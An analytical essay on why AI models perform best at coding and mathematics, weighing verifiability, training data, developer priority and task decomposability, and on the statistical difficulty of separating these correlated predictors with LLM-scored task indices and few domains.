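# Disentangling correlated predictors of AI task performance

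## Four explanations for why AI is strongest at coding and mathematics

Large language models are strongest at writing software and at mathematics, and weaker at plenty of work that people find no harder. People in the field call this profile "jagged". They have proposed four explanations: coding and mathematics are easy to check, people have written a great deal about them, AI companies put unusual effort into them, and the work splits into short steps. Any of these properties could produce the pattern, but they occur together in the same domains, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for one explanation over another.

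AI is clearly strongest at coding and mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models helped its engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. It also reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer program can check every line. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, measured in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had added a notice that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant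 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models were advancing quickly at work relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure.

METR's update also covered work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X that a model able to coherently reorganize a codebase of 100,000 lines will also advise someone to walk to the car wash to get their car washed.

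AI performance varies widely across the tasks grouped under "coding". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's internal figures for its own agents. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). An adequate explanation has to cover these differences among software tasks as well as the gap between software and philosophy.

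### How models learn, and how people measure them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge sample of web pages, books and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. What the model learns at this stage depends heavily on what people have written down. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), companies at the start of 2025 followed pretraining with two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then steers it toward answers that people prefer.

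During 2025 companies added another major training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or running tests on code, and the training procedure changes the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because no person has to grade the attempts, this loop can run at enormous scale. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) explains that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label answers as correct. Mathematics and code are the typical material, but developers can extend the method to other domains. A model that never produces a right answer earns no reward and has nothing to learn from, so it needs some initial competence, most of which comes from pretraining.

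Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For its time-horizon benchmark, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. All are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can evaluate.

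This means a leading measure of AI progress samples mostly from work that is easy to check. METR acknowledges this limitation. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work holistically instead of by algorithm. Part of AI's lead in coding may therefore be limited to work that automatic tests cover.

### Four candidate predictors

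**Verifiability** is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can judge whether a finished answer is right. It would raise performance by making reinforcement learning possible, because a model can practise on tasks that a program can grade. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) wrote that the practice environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). He called verifiability the most predictive feature of whether the current kind of AI will automate a job, as having an exact, easily specified procedure was for the hand-written programs of the 1980s. If verifiability matters, then between two tasks with the same structure, equal investment and equal amounts written about them, models should do better on the one with an automatic checker. This advantage should emerge during reinforcement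 learning and be small or absent after pretraining alone.

**Data abundance** is how much material relevant to a task was available for training. It affects performance mainly through pretraining. A model trained on examples of a technique in thousands of contexts has more to generalize from than one trained on examples in ten, and programmers have published vast amounts of code, manuals and discussions of what went wrong. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that if two subjects have the same checker and no company targets either, AI should perform better on the better-documented one. Comparing two obscure programming languages could test this, if one had ten times as much public code as the other.

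**Developer priority** is how much effort, data and compute AI companies put into a domain, for commercial or other reasons. Companies decide which experts to hire, which practice environments to build and which data to buy. Karpathy argued in his post on X that revenue and market size determine what goes into the training mix for reinforcement learning. The public internet and the rules of arithmetic are the same for every company, so if priority matters, companies with different businesses should produce models with different strengths. A skill should also improve sharply when a company starts prioritizing it, as Karpathy thinks happened with chess in GPT-4.

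**Decomposability** is how far a task divides into short steps that can be done separately. The argument for it is that errors accumulate over linked steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 100 linked steps about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If the work is instead split into ten separate blocks of ten steps, and each failed block can be retried once, each block succeeds about 99.1% of the time and the whole job about 91%. The distinctive prediction is that if two tasks have the same total length and the same final check, AI should do better on the one that splits cleanly.

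That arithmetic holds only if something detects each failed block, so the benefit of retrying depends on being able to verify the blocks individually. Verifiability may also contribute to the splitting itself. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy describes models that learned to break problems into intermediate calculations through training on verifiable rewards. If so, some of the splitting is a skill produced by reinforcement learning rather than a property of the task.

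METR's choice of tasks counts somewhat against the crudest version of the decomposability explanation. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it looks for tasks that can't be trivially divided, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new fault. Models have improved steeply on these tasks too. Their success could still depend heavily on subtler forms of division.

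### Verifier's law and what it is about

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the verifiability explanation a name and a more exact form. He started from the observation that checking and solving can differ greatly in cost. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. A new diet is the reverse: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to the task's verifiability. He gave five conditions:

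1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond marking them right or wrong.

A program with a thorough set of tests comes close to meeting all five, since the share of tests it passes gives a rough ranking.

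As worded, the law is about trainability, meaning how much a model improves when someone trains it on the task. Readers often take it as a claim about capability level, meaning how well a model does the task now. Wei's post invites the slide. He follows the law with a forecast that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and later expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks. A crude sum keeps the two ideas apart:

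*level after training = starting level + (amount of training × gain per unit of training)*

Wei's verifier's law is about how much a model improves per unit of training. Data abundance mainly affects the starting level, and developer priority mainly affects the amount of training. Decomposability could plausibly affect both the starting level and the gain per unit. A model can therefore be good at summarizing a news article, which has no answer key, because pretraining gave it a high starting level. It can also be bad at a perfectly checkable puzzle that nobody trained it on. Neither case would contradict the law. Testing it properly requires knowing how much training went into each task, which companies rarely publish.

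The law is popular, but Wei's own evidence for it is limited. He notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but also that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. There are therefore very few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and the record of solved benchmarks would look much the same if verifiability made no difference to training.

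He also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and test cases with ample coverage do the same for many coding problems. Someone has to pay for the key and the tests, so the domains AI companies care about will tend to become more verifiable. A correlation between verifiability and performance could therefore partly reflect how much companies spent on a domain.

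### Karpathy's formula

By April 2026 Karpathy had concluded that verifiability was only part of the answer. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a post on his own blog about a public conversation with Stephanie Zhan of the investment firm Sequoia, includes this rough formula:

*capability spike ~= verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value*

A language model wrote that line in a summary of Karpathy's views. As an experiment, he had given the model his recent posts and a transcript of the talk, and he published the summary, remarking that he had read it and found no glaring mistakes. In the cleaned-up transcript, he puts the idea more loosely, as "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'", and in his post on X he wrote that he was still not fully satisfied with the account.

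If the factors are multiplied, a domain that scores near zero on any one of them gets no spike, whereas if they are added, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Multiplying is the more natural choice for the reinforcement-learning stage, where a checker is useless if no company trains on it, but it would be a poor description of skills that come straight from pretraining.

Two of the four factors, economic value and attention, also overlap. By Karpathy's account, economic value matters because it leads companies to give a domain attention, so multiplying the two counts one influence twice. Both fall under developer priority in the terms used above. The formula does not include decomposability.

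One of Karpathy's examples shows how hard it is to separate the factors even in a single case. He complains that models write code that works but is bloated and awkwardly organized, and that they cannot simplify it when he asks. He suggests that training includes no reward for the aesthetics of code, or no good enough reward, which sounds like a problem of verifiability. Moments later he says that nothing fundamental prevents improvement and that the labs just haven't done it yet, which is an explanation based on developer priority. Both explanations may well be true, and we cannot tell from the example which matters more.

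### How the predictors line up across domains

The ratings below are rough judgements about typical tasks, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a step.

| Domain | Verifiability | Data abundance | Developer priority | Decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in common languages, with tests | High | High | High | High |
| Competition mathematics | High | High | High | High |
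| Software in rare languages, with tests | High | Low | Low | High |
| Sudoku and similar logic puzzles | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Essays and fiction | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Designing AI evaluations | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Testing the long-term effects of a diet | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Researchers can learn almost nothing about which factor explains AI's strength at coding by comparing coding with philosophy, because coding rates higher in every column. Rare languages, logic puzzles and essays are more useful because their ratings differ from column to column.

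### Why the answer matters

The explanations lead to different forecasts for work that is hard to check, which includes a lot of AI safety research. For instance, a program cannot check in seconds whether a model would behave well in circumstances that nobody has tested. Companies are nonetheless counting on AI to help with it. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

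If verifiability is the main cause, that hope is doubtful. AI would speed up the measurable parts of AI development well before it could do the parts of safety research that depend on judgement, and the gap would persist until someone found trustworthy ways to check the work. If developer priority is the main cause, the gap is largely a matter of choice, and a company or government could narrow it by paying for expert data and training environments in safety research. If data is the main cause, progress would be slower because the field is young and its literature small, though researchers could add to it by recording more of how they work. If decomposability is the main cause, safety research should become easier for AI as people learn to divide it up and as models get better at long tasks that are hard to divide.

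It is also uncertain how far skill gained in one domain carries over to another, which affects all of these forecasts. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that more capable systems might transfer what they learn from domains where data is easy to collect. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought that learning to handle unusual cases will often have to happen inside real organizations doing real tasks, which limits its speed. If transfer is strong enough, AI would get better at hard-to-check work whichever explanation of its strength at coding is right.

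AI already shows signs of improving at hard-to-check work. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The improvement could come from skills transferring from coding, or from deliberate effort, since AI companies badly want to automate their own research. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

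## Scoring tasks for verifiability, data and other features

The High, Medium and Low ratings in the table above are too coarse for statistics. To measure how much verifiability matters, a researcher needs a numerical score for each feature of each task in a large set. Economists who study which jobs AI could affect have produced the largest such sets. They start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into short task statements, and have a language model score every statement against a written rubric.

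### Eight marks for each task

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built the Reinforcement Learning (RL) Feasibility Index, which estimates how feasible it would be to build a practice environment in which a model could learn a given task. They submitted 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash for scoring. The model first classifies whether a task requires a physical body. If it does, as most of a dishwasher's or stonemason's tasks do, the task scores zero and is not rated further, because the practice environments would exist only in software. This step excluded 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores and left 10,045.

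Each remaining task gets a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions, with 10 always the most favourable to reinforcement learning. The last column below gives each dimension's correlation with verification across these tasks. A correlation of 1 means two scores have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have none.

| Dimension | What a 10 means | Mean mark | Correlation with verification |
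|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 | – |
| Environment simulability | The setting is digital and trivially cheap to copy | 5.6 | 0.82 |
| State observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 | 0.79 |
| Task variability | Every instance has the same structure | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Sequential decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 | 0.85 |
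| Feedback density and decomposability | Signals arrive continuously, for each step | 5.9 | 0.92 |
| Tool accessibility | The work runs through text, code or programming interfaces | 6.6 | 0.03 |
| Output tangibility | The product can stand alone for grading | 6.6 | 0.68 |

The dimensions cover similar ground to Karpathy's three requirements for a practice environment (resettable, efficient and rewardable), plus several properties of the task itself. The index is a rescaled average:

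*index = (mean of the eight marks − 1) ÷ 9 × 100*

A task scores 0 if all eight of its ratings are 1 and 100 if they are all 10. Tasks that pass the gate score 52 on average. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by O\*NET's importance ratings. Data entry keyers have the highest score, at 76, and computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average of any broad group, at 56.

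Under equal weighting, a task with a 1 for verification and a 10 for everything else would score 87.5, well above data entry, even though nobody could tell a model whether it had done the task correctly. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend the equal weights by pointing out that a perfectly verifiable task that nobody can simulate is no more suitable than a perfectly simulable task that nobody can verify. That seems right, but it supports multiplying the marks or taking the lowest, since an average lets a high mark on one dimension make up for a disqualifying mark on another. The choice probably changes few scores, because tasks with such uneven marks are rare.

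### How closely the marks move together

Verification and feedback density correlate at 0.92. Feedback marks average 0.7 points higher than verification marks. The published spreads imply that, apart from this constant difference, the two marks on a task typically differ by about 0.8 of a point, on a scale that allows only whole numbers. So most of the index's information about verification as distinct from feedback comes from one-point differences in a language model's marking. Verification and output tangibility correlate at 0.68, so they are easier to separate.

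Tool accessibility correlates only weakly with the other seven dimensions (−0.03 to 0.26), whereas those seven correlate with one another at about 0.75 on average. This makes sense because a psychotherapist's written notes and a payroll calculation both reach a computer as text, but only the payroll calculation has an exact right answer.

Two summary statistics describe the whole set. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted combination of marks that captures the most variation between tasks. The first such combination accounts for 69.0% of the variation and gives positive weight to all eight dimensions. The next accounts for 13.2% and is almost entirely tool accessibility. The other statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how far a set of items behaves like repeated measurements of one thing. With *k* items and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is:

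*alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is 8 and *r* is about 0.59, which gives the published value of 0.919. Such a high value is desirable in a questionnaire meant to measure one trait, but it is a problem when the aim is to tell the traits apart, because the separate effects of correlated marks are hard to estimate in a regression.

Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. Feedback density and decomposability share a single mark, so the index cannot separate them. The rubric describes the lowest verification mark partly as having no product to inspect, which is also what a low tangibility mark means. Frequent feedback requires a way to judge unfinished work, so a task that nobody can verify will rarely have it.

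### An index that includes data abundance

The RL Feasibility Index has no mark for data. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, does score it, along with three other features, on about 19,000 O\*NET tasks:

- **Data abundance:** how many digital examples of the task exist.
- **Tacit knowledge:** how much the task depends on judgement and intuition that people struggle to put into words.
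- **Performance variance:** how much trained professionals differ in how well they do it. The theory is that evolution has polished skills such as seeing and grasping until nearly everyone has them, which makes them hard for machines to match, while people vary widely at recent skills such as mathematics.
- **Algorithmic gap:** how far the human brain still learns or performs the task more efficiently than a neural network.

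Three language models scored each feature of a task 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is the most automatable, and Schaal averaged the features with equal weights. Tacit knowledge is reverse-scored, so a 2 means a beginner could do the task by following clear procedures. Schaal found that the tacit knowledge score correlates negatively with the other three. Tasks with plenty of data and little human advantage tend to need experience.

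Schaal's index has no physical gate, which probably inflates some of its correlations. The rubric's example of scarce data is adjusting machinery by feel and sound, and its example of a large human advantage is repairing plumbing. Physical work therefore scores low on both features, so the two would correlate across the whole economy even if they were unrelated among desk jobs.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink show how large this effect can be by comparing their index with a widely used measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The two measures correlated at 0.91 across all occupations, but at only 0.38 among tasks that passed the physical gate. With human judges instead of GPT-4, the corresponding correlations were 0.85 and −0.10.

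Schaal's rubric also uses debugging code as its example of abundant data, and writing software documentation as its example of a minimal human advantage. Schaal acknowledges that these examples may have raised the scores for software engineering, though he doubts that they drive the wider results. This is a serious weakness when the scores are used to explain AI's strength at coding, because the prompt already included ratings for two software tasks.

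### Real correlations or one marker's habits

The scores in the RL Feasibility Index could easily show a halo effect, where a good overall impression raises the ratings of separate features. For example, a teacher who likes an essay may give it higher marks for grammar, structure and originality alike. Gemini gave all eight scores for a task in a single response, after reasoning about the task "holistically" and predicting which dimension would score lowest, as it was required to do. The prompt also indicated which features were supposed to go together, by stating that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes and simulable environments.

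There is some evidence against a pure halo effect. If a general impression had influenced every score, tool accessibility should have risen with the other features, and it didn't. Schaal's models also gave all their scores in one response, yet tacit knowledge was negatively correlated with the other features. A model can evidently score some features separately, but a narrower halo is still possible among those that sound most alike, such as verification and feedback.

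Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than the high correlations imply, because part of it comes from the physical gate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The three sets of scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 for individual tasks and at about 0.97 for occupations. These figures include all the zeros from the gate, on which any two models agreed for about 94% to 95% of tasks. If two models agreed that often about the gate but their scores for the remaining tasks were unrelated, their task scores would still correlate at about 0.73, based on the published averages and spreads. The actual correlations are clearly higher, so the models also agree about digital tasks, though less closely than they do overall.

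Agreement on the total doesn't rule out a halo either, since three models with the same bias would produce the same totals. The published agreement figures cover only the overall index, but telling the explanations apart requires differences between dimensions, which are much harder to measure. Suppose 95% of the variation in each mark were signal and the rest independent noise. If two marks correlated at 0.92, only about 38% of the variation in the *difference* between them would be signal.

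A useful test would be to correlate one model's verification scores with another model's feedback scores. If the correlation fell far below 0.92, much of the original correlation probably arose because a model tends to give the two features similar scores when it scores them in the same response. A small drop would be less conclusive, since models trained on similar text may share the same associations.

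Task scores can also depend on which model assigns them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the rubric behind the Eloundou measure to three frontier models. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. When they used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment by county, the result went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on which model had scored the tasks.

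This is compatible with correlations of 0.97, because a correlation isn't affected by one model scoring consistently higher than another. GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average of 59.6 on the RL Feasibility Index and Gemini gave them 52.0, yet the two ranked occupations in nearly the same order. The Eloundou rubric also sorts tasks into a few categories by whether AI could halve the time, so a small difference in estimated time savings moves many tasks into a different category. Rankings therefore seem fairly dependable, but absolute levels much less so. The rankings from Schaal's models agreed less, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81. The weakest of these models rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which may be why pharmacy technicians ranked among the five most automatable occupations.

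Scores can also be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, examined three older exposure measures across 773 occupations. An index of how much cognitive ability a job requires correlated at 0.70 with the Eloundou measure and at 0.85 with a measure based on people's ratings of how AI applications relate to human abilities. Those ratings covered more than ten separate applications, but a single factor captured about 88% of their variation. A third measure, which compares job descriptions with the text of AI patents, hardly correlated with the cognitive index (0.13). Rai concludes that the judgement-based scores largely relabel cognitive work as exposure to AI.

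Rai did not test the RL Feasibility Index. The index's physical gate removes the most obvious version of the problem, and what remains does not look like cognitive difficulty. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks rank at the top, while physicists and writers score low even though their work is almost entirely digital. My best guess is that the main factor captures routine, rule-governed work.

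*Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University paper by the same three economists, points out that the approach is also circular, because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what AI is good at. If a model gives coding a high score for verifiability partly because that text describes AI as good at coding, the score will predict AI's success at coding whether or not verifiability causes it.

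### Measuring verifiability from behaviour

Researchers can avoid asking for opinions by observing what happens when something checks real answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had language models solve problems from nine benchmarks and had models judge the answers without seeing the answer key. They then calculated how much a solver would improve if it kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one:

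*verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct*

Suppose a solver is right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 32 percentage points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate gives no gain.

Across 37 models, gains were larger for school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic problem than for questions about science, social science and common sense. A model can check a Sudoku solution by applying the rules alone, but checking a factual answer generally requires knowledge of the fact.

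Verifier gain measures whether checking an answer is easier than solving the problem for a judge without the answer key. A different property matters most for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is whether a program can grade answers instantly. The science questions have this property because they come with answer keys, so a developer can train on them. Verifier gain is closer to the asymmetry that Wei started from.

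Verifier gain depends on the models as well as the task. Models gained least from checking their own answers, perhaps because the stronger ones already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Tasks that were easy to solve also tended to be easy to verify, and when a different model did the checking, gains were larger on the easier tasks. Using verifier gain to predict AI performance would therefore be partly circular, because the gain partly reflects how easily models already solve the task.

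Another approach is to measure how much of what people value in a piece of work a program can detect. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real decisions, such as which answers people accepted on a forum and which code changes a project adopted. They predicted these decisions using only the results of executable programs, and compared the predictions with those of the best model they could train on the full text. They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so 0.5 is chance. The last column below shows the programs' improvement over chance as a share of the full-text model's improvement.

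| Decision | Programs only | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes merged on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.692 | 26% |
| Accepted programming answers | 0.639 | 0.764 | 53% |
| Bounties for programming answers | 0.739 | 0.811 | 77% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.688 | 40% |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 0.591 | 0.644 | 63% |
| Bounties for mathematics answers | 0.691 | 0.738 | 80% |
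| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.760 | 52% |
| Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.792 | 37% |

Programs capture about as much of what makes a joke popular as of what makes a programming answer acceptable. The low figure for merged code is provisional, but it fits Karpathy's complaint about code that works but is awkward, and METR's finding that agents do worse under holistic scoring. Software counts as highly verifiable if success means passing the tests, but it may not if success means satisfying the project's maintainers.

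These shares don't show how far a program can check correctness, because the programs also measure surface features such as length. For accepted mathematics answers, the correctness checks alone barely beat chance. This could be because most posted answers are already correct, so people choose between them on clarity. The full model may also rely on irrelevant cues. When Spangher and colleagues removed everything associated with a list of suspect features, its score on accepted mathematics answers fell from 0.644 to 0.579, below the programs' score. The adjustment probably removed some information about genuine quality too, so the 63% is a rough estimate.

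### No measured success, and missing predictors

Neither of the two indices uses any measurement of how well AI performs the tasks. Both average their features with equal weights chosen in advance, rather than weights estimated from results. Schaal's main evidence of validity is a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou measure, which also consists of a language model's judgements. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave validation against actual automation to future work. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says that nobody can yet compare predictions of this kind with evidence, so nobody knows whether they are correct.

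The RL Feasibility Index also scores tasks on only some of the candidate explanations. It has no mark for data abundance, and the marking model is prompted to assume a capable pretrained model with broad knowledge of language, code and the world. This in effect treats the starting level as adequate for every task, although the data explanation depends on differences in that level. Schaal's index, by contrast, has a mark for data but none for verifiability or feedback.

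Both indices rate O\*NET tasks, so a researcher could match them task by task and estimate how closely verifiability and data abundance are correlated. The estimate would still rely on language models' ratings of how much data exists, rather than a count of the data any company trained on.

Neither index measures developer priority. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that building a training environment is a fixed cost, which pays off only for work that people do at sufficient scale. However, their index measures whether someone could build the environment, not whether anyone has. A task description does not include that information because it depends on what AI companies have chosen to spend.

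## Why correlated features are hard to separate with few domains

Suppose someone filled these gaps by scoring developer priority and recording how often AI succeeds at each task. The natural next step would be a regression, which finds the weights that best predict success from the features:

*success = a + b₁ × verifiability + b₂ × data + b₃ × priority + b₄ × decomposability + error*

Each weight, or coefficient, estimates how much success changes when one feature rises by a point and the other three stay the same. The error is everything else that affects success. Several problems would remain even if every score were accurate, and collecting more tasks solves only the mildest of them.

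### Leaving a feature out

Developer priority is the hardest of the four features to score, so a realistic regression might omit it. The resulting error is called omitted-variable bias, and a version with two features shows where it comes from. Suppose that in truth

*success = a + b × verifiability + c × priority + error*

and that priority tends to rise with verifiability:

*priority = k + d × verifiability + remainder*

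The remainder is the part of priority that has nothing to do with verifiability. Putting the second equation into the first gives

*success = (a + c × k) + (b + c × d) × verifiability + (c × remainder + error)*

A regression on verifiability alone therefore estimates *b + c × d* instead of *b*. The bias, *c × d*, is the effect of priority multiplied by how steeply priority rises with verifiability. It is zero only if priority has no effect or no linear relation to verifiability.

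For example, suppose each point of verifiability adds 2 percentage points to the success rate, each point of priority adds 5, and each extra point of verifiability comes with 0.8 points of priority. A regression that omits priority would then estimate the effect of verifiability as 2 + 5 × 0.8 = 6 percentage points, three times its actual effect. Adding a million more tasks would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 6.

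The bias can also go in the opposite direction, and task difficulty is a likely cause. METR wrote in January 2026 that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Tasks are therefore harder in domains where AI is strong. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 57.9% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The same model scored 98% on 52 office tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). Taken at face value, these scores make AI look much better at office work than at coding.

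A regression on raw scores that doesn't control for task difficulty would understate the effect of whatever features make AI good at coding. Time horizons partly correct for this by putting tasks on a common scale of how long they take humans. They don't correct for cases where training on one domain also improves performance in a domain companies don't train on, which can make the second domain look as if it needed no training.

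### Putting every feature in

Adding priority to the regression removes the bias in the example but leaves less information for estimating each coefficient. The coefficient on verifiability depends only on the part of verifiability that the other features can't predict. If tasks that are easy to check are nearly always high priority too, the estimate depends on the few exceptions.

To see how much this costs, predict verifiability from the other features in a regression of its own, and let *R²* be the share of its variation that they account for. The share left over is *1 − R²*. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is approximately

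*standard error = s ÷ (√n × v × √(1 − R²))*

where *s* is the typical size of the error in the main regression, *n* is the number of independent tasks and *v* is the spread (standard deviation) of verifiability. The square of the standard error is the estimate's variance. Overlap with the other features multiplies that variance by *1 ÷ (1 − R²)*, which is called the variance inflation factor. It is 1 when the features are unrelated, 2 when *R²* is 0.5 and 10 when *R²* is 0.9.

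The RL Feasibility Index, in which a language model gave each task eight marks, shows how large these factors might be in practice. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report the variation along eight uncorrelated combinations of the marks: 5.521, 1.054, 0.583, 0.266, 0.218, 0.174, 0.120 and 0.065. These numbers are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between marks. The variance inflation factors are the diagonal entries of that table's inverse. The diagonal entries of any square matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, and inverting a matrix turns each eigenvalue into its reciprocal. So the eight factors add up to

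*1/5.521 + 1/1.054 + … + 1/0.065 ≈ 40.7*

which is about 5.1 per mark. The square root of 5.1 is about 2.25, so standard errors would typically be a little over twice as large as with unrelated marks.

Verification is harder to separate than this average suggests. Feedback density alone accounts for about 85% (0.92²) of the variation in the verification mark, so the variance inflation factor for verification is at least 6.5. Its standard error is therefore at least 2.5 times as large as it would be if verification were uncorrelated with the other features.

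These factors would be different for the four predictors, since the index has no mark for data or priority. But even a factor of 5 is manageable with enough tasks. It reduces precision as much as discarding four-fifths of the sample, so 10,000 independent tasks would give the same precision as 2,000 without overlap. If each task ends in success or failure, *s* is at most 0.5, and the standard error for a feature's effect (per standard deviation of the feature) would be at most about 0.5 percentage points without overlap and 1.1 with it. The researcher could detect effects of 2 or 3 percentage points, which would be more than good enough.

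### Ten thousand tasks in twenty domains

That calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same domain share training data, software tools and companies' decisions about what to train on. If a model does unexpectedly well on one tax question, it will probably do unexpectedly well on the next, so the second question adds less information than the first.

Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors for two tasks in the same domain, and let each domain have *m* tasks. The sum of *m* errors has a variance made up of *m* separate variances of *s²* each, plus *m × (m − 1)* shared terms of *ρ × s²* each. Dividing by *m²* gives the variance of the domain's average error:

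*variance = (s² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

The first bracket is what independent tasks would give, and the second is the penalty for sharing a domain. A sample of *n* tasks therefore carries as much information as this many independent ones:

*effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

With 10,000 tasks in 20 domains, *m* is 500. If *ρ* is 0.5, the sample is equivalent to 10,000 ÷ 250.5, or about 40, independent tasks. The standard error rises from 1.1 percentage points to about 18, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

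In this example, each domain provides about as much information as two independent tasks, however many the researcher collects from it. A million tasks in the same 20 domains would still be worth about 40 independent tasks. Spreading the original 10,000 over 40 domains would double the figure to 80. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but even at 0.1 the original sample would be worth only about 200 independent tasks.

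The full penalty applies only to features that are the same for every task in a domain. When a feature varies within domains, its own within-domain correlation multiplies *ρ*, which shrinks the penalty. Data abundance and developer priority probably vary little within a domain, so nearly the full penalty applies to them. A programming language has one body of public code, and a company that buys practice environments for spreadsheet work is usually investing in spreadsheets generally. Verifiability varies more within a domain, since some software tasks come with good tests and others don't.

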